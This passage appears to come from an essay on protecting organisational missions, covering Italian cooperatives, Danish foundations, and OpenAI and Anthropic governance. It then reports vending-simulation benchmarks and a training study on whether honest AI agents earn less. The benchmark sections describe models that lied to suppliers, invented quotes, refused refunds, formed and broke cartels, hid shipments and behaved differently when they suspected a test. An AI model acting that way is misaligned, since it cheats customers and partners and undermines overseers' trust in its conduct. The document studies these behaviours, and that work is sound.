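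The missions also have no common unit. A researcher can count the hired workers in a cooperative or the tobacco shares in a fund, but it is hard to compare the two as departures from a mission. It would be easier to record each organization's own constraint at its founding and check every year whether it still holds. Microfinance lenders and hospitals are better documented than the four types because every year the lenders report their average loan and the hospitals report their services. The nearest equivalent for a benefit corporation is the benefit report, which few companies in the early survey had produced.

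## Can a mission be protected against owners and competitors?

Members of British building societies voted to turn them into banks because each member could take home part of the reserves. Ben & Jerry's shareholders sold because Unilever offered far more than the market price. In both cases, the people who could end the mission stood to gain from doing so. A mission lock is a legal or financial arrangement that removes either the power to end the mission or the gain from ending it. Investors usually want both, so a lock tends to make capital scarcer or more expensive.

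### Reserves that no member can take

Italian law requires a worker cooperative to put at least 30% of its yearly profit into reserves that members can never divide among themselves, as Benveniste explains. If the cooperative closes, whatever is left goes to a fund that supports other cooperatives. The law also caps dividends on shares at 2.5 percentage points above the yield on postal savings bonds and limits outside financiers to a third of the votes.

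Suppose a cooperative's twenty members have built up €2 million in reserves. If they could divide the money, each would gain €100,000 by closing or selling the firm. Under the Italian rules, they get none of it. The rules do much less to prevent slower drift, such as replacing retiring members with hired workers.

Outsiders can buy neither control nor large dividends, so the cooperative has to grow mainly from loans and its own profits. If it earns 10% a year on its capital, that capital grows by 34% in ten years if it keeps 30% of its profits, and by 97% if it keeps 70%. A rival that earns the same return and keeps all of it grows by 159%, and can also sell shares. The state partly offsets this disadvantage by not taxing profits that go into the reserves.

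George, Fontanari and Tortia found in *Finance, Property Rights and Productivity in Italian Cooperatives* that cooperatives with more collectively owned capital were more productive, after adjusting for individually owned capital and industry. The horizon problem would lead us to expect the opposite, since members have little reason to save money they can never take out. The finding doesn't prove that locked reserves raise productivity, because productive cooperatives earn more and so have more to put into reserves.

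### Supermajorities and veto shares

A company can also write into its charter that dropping the mission requires more than a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, anyone with just over a third of the votes can block the change. Suppose founders who care about the mission hold 40%. If the company sells new shares equal to half the existing ones to other investors, the founders' holding falls to 27% and they can no longer block the change on their own. They therefore have to choose between raising that much money by selling shares and keeping their veto.

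A veto share, often called a golden share, avoids this dilution. The company gives one special share to a guardian, which has no claim on profits but must approve certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. The company can then sell any number of ordinary shares without weakening the veto. The German search engine Ecosia gave a foundation such a veto in 2018.

If a guardian can veto a sale, investors lose the chance of a lucrative takeover. If they see a 20% chance that a buyer will one day pay 50% more, a share otherwise worth 100 is worth 110. A veto that rules out the sale therefore lowers the price of each new share by about 9%. The guardian can also only refuse a sale. It can't make managers spend money on the mission.

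### Companies that a foundation owns

Founders can go further and give the company away. In 2022, Patagonia's founding family gave the voting shares to a trust and all the other shares to a non-profit. Such ownership is most common in Denmark, where, for example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. An industrial foundation is an independent non-profit whose main goal is to preserve a company. The foundation has no shareholders to demand dividends, and nobody can dissolve it while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt.

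In an average year, 1.5% of the foundation-owned companies closed or disappeared in a merger, against 2.8% of the others. After adjustment for size, profit and industry, the estimates imply these odds ratios, which for such rare events are nearly the same as hazard ratios:

| Foundation-owned companies compared with | Odds ratio for closure or merger | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies | 0.64 | 0.41 to 1.00 |
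| Other large companies | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| Family-owned companies | 0.71 | 0.45 to 1.14 |

The last row shows no clear advantage over family firms, which also have patient owners but no irrevocable lock.

The unadjusted survival figures show a larger gap. About 30% of foundation-owned companies lasted beyond 40 years, against 10% of the others. But founders typically set up a foundation when the company is around 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues also looked only at companies that had reached 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone, compared with 80% of the rest. These figures imply yearly exit rates of 1.2% and 5.2%, in line with the claim in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that foundation-owned companies live five times longer than others.

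That comparison doesn't account for company size. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, and large companies close less often. The adjusted ratio of 0.64 is a better guide than the fivefold difference. Even that ratio may overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders probably choose it for companies that already suit it. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they can't determine the direction of causation from their data.

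Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Equity, the part of a company's assets not financed by debt, was 52% of assets, against 42% at other companies. This fits the earlier theory that a firm lasts longer if its owners leave more money in it. Foundations replaced managers less often overall than other owners did, but they were quicker to do so after a loss. This suggests that lacking an owner who profits personally did not make them tolerate bad managers.

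The 2018 study did not test whether long-term ownership improves financial performance. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) examined the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. This result has the same selection problem, since a company has to do well to be among the 300 largest.

A foundation that wants to keep control of a company can't sell many shares, so the company depends on its own profits. Large foundation-owned companies scored significantly lower than other large companies on an index of investment that covered research spending and growth in assets. Thomsen and colleagues warn that the form suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion. In the United States, tax law also penalizes most charitable foundations that own more than 20% of a business.

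The Danish record shows that companies can do well for decades without owners who want to cash out. It is weaker evidence about missions that reduce profits, because an industrial foundation's main purpose is to keep its company going. A foundation whose charter ruled out profitable products would be a harder test.

### OpenAI's non-profit and its investors

Developers of the most capable AI models can't fund their growth from profits as Danish companies do, because they spend billions of dollars on computing long before they earn it back. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to combine mission locks with very large outside investments.

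OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Since a non-profit can't sell shares, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the earliest ones, and any profit above that cap would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the whole organization.

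That board used its power in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they couldn't force the staff to stay, and without the staff they would have had little left to control.

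In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business while the non-profit did separate charity work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed OpenAI's plans for about a year and won significant changes. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the plan, compares the three structures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

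| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the non-profit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Choice of directors, and safety decisions |
| What is its financial share? | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold in 15 years |

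The formal safety powers at OpenAI are considerable. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and a committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.

The effect of losing the profit caps is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published them in full. Suppose the caps had let investors take the first $200 billion. If total profits were $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $800 billion under the caps, while a 26% share would give it $260 billion. If total profits were $150 billion, it would have received almost nothing under the caps, while a 26% share would give it $39 billion. The caps therefore protected the mission in the case that worried the founders most, in which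 AI made its owners enormously rich.

OpenAI justified the change in *Built to benefit everyone* by saying that the new structure ensures the mission and commercial success advance together. Critics doubt that the non-profit will use its powers. Nearly the same people sit on the non-profit and commercial boards, and the promise of extra shares gives the non-profit a reason to prefer speed when caution might be safer. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since added some independence. The safety committee's chair sits only on the non-profit's board. So does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote.

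Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the non-profit opposes a removal, about 90% of the other votes have to support it. If new share sales cut the non-profit's stake to 15%, 78% of the other votes would be enough. Selling new shares therefore weakens this protection, as it does with a supermajority rule.

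In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay probably cost OpenAI some weeks of sales while rivals were releasing new models. The decision is weak evidence that the legal structure works, because a company with no mission might also hold back a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Stokel-Walker also notes that under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

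### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company therefore gave a special class of stock to a trust whose five members have no financial interest in Anthropic. The number of directors the trust can choose grew in stages to a majority of the board.

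Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before such a sale, describes five classes of stock that separate financial stakes from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of general votes | No |
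| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |

The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' votes decide the other three. New share sales don't dilute the founders' 50.1% (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). These protections did not deter investors. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with ordinary voting rights, and investors may accept terms from a fast-growing company that they would refuse from a struggling one.

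The trust has less control over the board than its four seats suggest. In October 2026, one seat had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive could break ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so for months the trust's appointees had no working majority. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on TechCrunch's coverage, a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the four seats and let employees vote on it, so the trust can be sure of filling only three.

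The 2023 design also lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without its members' consent. Anthropic's reason is that the trust is an experiment, and the company might need to correct mistakes in it. That is sensible, but stockholders could use the same clause to remove the trust in a crisis, when the company would need it most. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and found no explicit rule that leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to the board. Since the founders control the general vote, Anthropic's locks protect the mission mainly from outside investors and less from the founders themselves.

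### Commitments that Anthropic kept and loosened

Founders and managers can change a company's policies without touching its charter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safety measures for stronger models and committed the company to pause training if those measures fell behind. In May 2025 the company followed the policy when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against theft of the model and its misuse for biological weapons.

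A revision in February 2026 dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only if it holds when rivals don't pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the registration statement as taking a similar position, in which Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow the development of AI by itself.

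In the same month, the company kept another commitment at a cost to its business. The US defense department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

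The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, which was tiny next to Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 45% in three months by Mowshowitz's account. The label posed a much larger risk, which the company also accepted. Anthropic could state both limits exactly, and anyone could see if it gave them up. Keeping the promise to pause would have hurt the company far more, because it could have fallen behind every competitor at once.

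### Whether a careful company has to stay at the frontier

Anthropic's main argument for competing hard is that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which commercial success pays for. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices, and few would copy a failing company. This argument can also justify loosening a constraint.

Suppose customers use 100 units of AI in total. Each unit from an ordinary developer does 3 units of harm, and each unit from a careful developer does 1.

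| What the careful developer does | Its market share | Harm per unit it sells | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its rules and its customers | 30% | 1 | 240 |
| Keeps its rules and loses customers | 10% | 1 | 280 |
| Loosens its rules and keeps customers | 30% | 2 | 270 |
| Drops its rules | 30% | 3 | 300 |

Loosening the rules is better than losing customers, but only until the careful company's harm per unit reaches about 2.3. Beyond that, the world would be better off if the company had kept its rules and shrunk. The strongest objection to the argument is that nobody has measured these quantities for real AI companies, so a company can always believe it is still below the limit and make a long series of small concessions that each look justified.

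Critics also worry that a strong, careful company speeds up everyone else. If its competition makes the whole market 10% larger, loosening its rules leads to a total harm of 297, which is more than if it had kept them and shrunk. Mowshowitz's summary of the registration statement gives this worry some support. According to the summary, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, which many safety researchers consider especially dangerous.

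OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Delaware's attorney general got OpenAI to adopt the charter's principles in 2025, but Not For Private Gain points out that this promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation and so doesn't legally bind it.

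No legal protection for a mission can prevent a loss of market share. A trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, and a veto can stop a buyer who would drop it, but neither can win back customers who prefer a cheaper or less restricted model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), asks whether American companies will rethink their guardrails as they face competition from Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

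Spending commitments make a loss of customers more dangerous. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing or raising money, and trustees can't cancel a contract by replacing a director. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. A mission-minded board could halt a release, but the company would still owe the money it had committed.

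Foundation-owned companies in Denmark avoid much of this pressure by borrowing little and growing only as fast as their profits allow. An AI company that did the same would probably fall behind its rivals within months unless a law or agreement slowed them too.

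## Do AI agents that follow ethical rules earn less than agents that break them?

Trusts and charters bind the companies that build AI, but an AI system can also have constraints of its own. Its developer may train it not to lie, or its user may forbid certain actions. These limits start to cost money when the system works as an agent, meaning it orders goods, sets prices or answers customers without a person approving each step. A value-constrained AI agent refuses some profitable actions because of the values or rules its developer or user gave it, much as Norway's fund refuses to hold tobacco shares.

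Most of the evidence comes from simulated businesses. Agents that lied and refused refunds earned more than honest ones in some tests and less in others. Skill at buying cheaply and avoiding swindlers seems to have mattered more than honesty.

### A simulated vending business

Most of this evidence comes from a business simulation run by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models. In the first version, models had trouble running the business at all. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that even the best models had runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

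Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the model fails to pay that fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after the model agrees, and others go out of business. Customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final bank balance across five or six runs.

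In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location, and each model's score depends only on its own balance. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models in the July games knew that their rivals were AI systems but couldn't tell which model ran which machine, because they went by human names.

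The instructions tell each model that "your primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance", and that nothing else will count at the end of the year. A model that lies to a supplier is therefore pursuing the goal it was given, and any honesty must come mostly from its training. The results show how models behave when a user asks only for profit, and are much weaker evidence of how they would behave if the user also asked for honesty.

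### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, up from $5,478. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs, which credited the model's skill at negotiating, setting prices and building a supplier network. Some of the negotiating was dishonest. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while also ordering from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. The model also made up rival quotes and listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year. In the Arena it recruited all three competitors into a price cartel. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* concluded that the model had "boosted profits by bending rules to the breaking point".

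April's results made that explanation look less convincing. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much like its predecessor, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat it in the Arena. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when it bargained, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Andon Labs' one reservation about GPT-5.5 was that it had joined price cartels. When each model ran alone, however, Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 and GPT-5.5 earned $7,524.

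In May, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing than in earlier models and none of their deception. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid suppliers about twice the price Opus 4.7 had negotiated. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to cut the price when sales stopped. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

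Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went back to misbehaving in June, and earned little from it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model started every cartel in five Arena games, but finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5, which never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

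In July, Claude Opus 5 reached a record $11,182 on its own, but this was only $245 more than Opus 4.7, and the margin of error on its average is about $2,100. In the Arena it finished with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at about $7,400 and well ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

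Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model may seldom deceive people in ordinary use but do so often when its only goal is to increase a bank balance.

### Models released since September

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three newer models in September, with six solo runs each and four Arena games between them.

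| Model | Average solo balance | Average Arena balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, but none of them colluded on prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had been paying those lower prices for months. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it was never charged for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

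Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 when each ran the business alone, but refusing cartels can't explain that gap because neither model had rivals to collude with. Both models lied to suppliers and avoided refunds.

By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Claude had recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it, and it suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs says this caution explains only part of the poor result.

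### Honesty and skill

Ten of these models can be ranked by what they earned alone and by whether Andon Labs caught them lying to suppliers.

| Model | Solo balance | Lied to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
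| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under $7,343 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Under $7,343 | Yes |

The three honest models include the most profitable of the ten, GPT-6 Astra, and two of the three least profitable, one of them Opus 4.8. Lying is therefore unlikely to be the main source of profit, and honesty does not seem to raise profit by itself. The models differ in size, age and developer, and those differences probably explain most of the ranking.

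Opus 4.8 behaved better but performed worse, and its honesty doesn't explain the poor performance. A model can recognize that a $9,000 membership is a swindle, and keep its machine full, without lying. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, its published report on the model, also identifies weak resistance to adversarial agents as a problem, according to a post on Backlist.

Andon Labs repeated the test at a lower setting for how much Opus 4.8 reasons before it acts, and the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning. This filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often, and Andon Labs thinks it forgot things as a result. The model's training was the same at both settings, so at least part of the shortfall had nothing to do with its values.

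In negotiation, it is harder to tell gains made by lying from gains made by skill. Opus 4.7 got much better prices than Opus 4.8, but it also invented competing quotes, which probably account for some of the savings. The honest models that did well must have found low prices another way, by bargaining persistently or looking for cheaper suppliers. Andon Labs lists both habits as common among the top models.

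Andon Labs' real-world projects have gone badly for reasons that also have little to do with ethics. Futurism reports that an AI agent running a kiosk in a newspaper's offices ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters there talked it into giving away its stock. The company later opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes as having no customers and losing money fast.

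### What refusing refunds and inventing quotes were worth

Andon Labs estimated that Opus 5 gained no more than about $424 a run by refusing refunds, which is about 4% of the $11,182 it earned alone and a tenth of the $4,333 gap between it and GPT-6 Astra. In the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid an average of $109 a game in refunds, compared with about $1.40 for Opus 5, and still finished roughly $400 ahead. Paying customers what they are owed seems to cost an agent about as much as giving away a few percent of its income costs a firm.

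Lies to suppliers may be worth more, because they affect the wholesale price of everything the machine sells. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. If Opus 5.5 then bought 3,000 sodas a year, it would save $1,050, or 11% of what it earned on average.

This overstates the gain from lying, since an honest buyer could also have asked the new supplier for a discount. If honest bargaining would have brought the price down to $1.10, the lie saved only another 10 cents a soda, or $300 a year. Measuring the difference would require two equally skilled buyers who approach the same suppliers, one who lies and one who doesn't.

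### When refusing a cartel costs nothing

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that paid its refunds, also behaved unethically. In one July game, the three models were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

Suppose the location sells 300 drinks a day and customers always choose the cheapest, which Andon Labs says they nearly always do in the Arena. If the agreement holds, each machine sells 100 drinks and earns $65 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192. If the others retaliate the next day and the price falls to $1.60, each of the three earns $10 a day. After four days, the machine that broke the agreement has earned $222, compared with $260 if it had kept it.

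Suppose one of the three refuses to join because it considers price-fixing wrong. If the other two raise their price to $2.15 anyway, the one that refused can openly charge $2.14 and earn $192 a day for as long as they keep that price. Refusing costs it money, $55 a day, only if all three would otherwise have joined and kept to the agreement.

This fits the June games, in which GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel and beat Fable 5, which had started all of them. It would also explain why Opus 5, which kept making deals and breaking them, gained so little. But some agreements hold. In one game, Opus 4.8 and its partners raised the prices of their main drinks by about 34%, and Opus 4.8 wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". An agent that always refuses to collude gives up the profit from such agreements.

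Most other rules put the sellers that follow them at a disadvantage. A rival that joins a cartel raises its price and loses customers to the honest seller, but a rival that cheats its suppliers lowers its costs and can undercut the honest seller. Shleifer drew the same distinction between bribes that raise a firm's costs and bribes that lower them.

### What the models believed and who enforced the rules

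Many of the models knew or suspected that the business was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Elsewhere it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered a deal it could pass off as "market stabilization". A model that breaks rules because nobody real gets hurt might behave better in a real shop, while a model that suspects a test may behave worse there. Suspecting a test may also make a model so wary that it loses money, as happened with Fable 5.2.

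Andon Labs notes that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest deal, it usually did so to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". An agent that refuses only when it expects to be caught would stop behaving well without supervision. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs guesses that its limits depend more on how easy an action is to detect than on how much harm it does.

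The penalties were weak. An Arena model can report a rival for unfair behavior, but Opus 4.8 fixed prices after reasoning that the simulation's rules didn't forbid it. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but later moved toward similar deals anyway. In a real market, an executive who fixed prices could go to prison. Even a modest penalty could make refusing refunds unprofitable. If refusing them gains $424 a year and a successful complaint costs $5,000, the refusals lose money once the annual chance of such a complaint exceeds about 8%.

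Rewards for honesty are just as scarce. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and day of the week among the things that drive sales, but not the seller's reputation. Frank argued that responsible firms survive because customers and employees trust them and prefer to deal with them. A vending machine has no employees, and its simulated customers apparently don't remember who refused them a refund. Because the simulation leaves out most of the ways honesty could raise profits, it probably makes dishonesty look more profitable than it would be in a business with regular customers. GPT-5.5's win in April and GPT-6 Astra's high score are more impressive for that reason.

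The small number of runs is another limit. Andon Labs publishes margins of error that are mostly between $1,000 and $1,600. If a model's balance varies by about $1,300 from one run to the next, five runs per model can reliably distinguish two models only when their true averages are at least about $2,300 apart. Five runs are therefore enough to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from Opus 5, but not Opus 5 from Opus 4.7.

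The evidence on conduct is as uncertain as the evidence on earnings. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more chances to propose a deal, but the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

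### Models trained to win customers

In Vending-Bench, models compete only after their training is over. Developers could also train models through competition, by rewarding a model whenever it makes a sale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this kind of training affects honesty. They trained language models to succeed with simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured how the models' behavior had changed.

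| Setting | Gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The models became less honest even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. This is worrying for anyone who relies on instructions to keep an agent honest, since a developer who rewards only sales may train the agent to be less honest without meaning to. It resembles Shleifer's account of owners who gradually give up a scruple under competition, except that training changes the model without anyone having to decide to give up honesty.

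It is less clear whether dishonesty caused the gains. If 10% of the sales pitches were deceptive before training, a 14% rise makes that 11.4%, so only 1.4 pitches in every hundred became deceptive. For those pitches to explain the whole 6.3% rise in sales, a deceptive pitch would have to sell about nine times as much as an honest one. If half the pitches were deceptive at the start, it would still have to sell about 2.6 times as much. It is more likely that the models mostly became more persuasive in general, and that deception grew along with this.

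If so, an honest version could have kept much of the gain. Deception could explain more of the gain on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. El and Zou found that training for success can make models less honest, but their results don't show how much a model would lose if its developer also penalized every false claim. Populist rhetoric is also a doubtful measure of misconduct, because a candidate can be populist and truthful.

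### A test with the same model on both sides

None of these experiments compares the same model under two different sets of rules, which would answer the question most directly. Every ranking of honest and dishonest models compares models that also differ in developer, training method and skill. El and Zou compare models before and after training, but the training changed their skill at persuasion as well as their honesty.

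A better experiment would run the same model with two sets of instructions. The first would contain only the goal of reaching the highest balance. The second would add rules to tell suppliers the truth, pay every valid refund and join no cartel. The difference in average balance would measure what the rules cost that model, provided that it obeyed them. The experimenters would have to check its emails and refunds, because the result would understate that cost if the model ignored the rules.

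Such a test would need many more runs than Andon Labs has used so far to detect a small difference in earnings. With a spread of $1,300 between runs, detecting a difference of $424 would take about 150 runs of each version. It would take about five times as many if the published margins describe the uncertainty of the averages and not the spread between single runs. Simulating a year costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so 150 runs of each version would cost about $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $140,000 with Opus 5.5. Detecting a difference of $2,000 a year would take about seven runs of each version, which would cost about $1,500 with GPT-6 Sol.

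The same design would work in the Arena, where a model bound by the rules could compete directly with an unbound copy of itself. Unlike solo runs, this would show whether the bound copy loses customers to the unbound one. Each game would also need a third seller that is not a copy, because two copies of the same model may set nearly the same prices and split the customers evenly whatever their rules.

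## How far does the record of human organizations apply to AI agents?

A vending simulation covers one year, and the model does not change during it. The main argument that AI agents with values will lose out concerns what happens as companies keep choosing, copying and modifying agents for years. Cooperatives, funds and banks go through a similar process, but agents can multiply and change much faster than any firm.

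### The case that constrained agents lose

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI agents as it shapes animals. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new models from old ones, and copy whatever works best.

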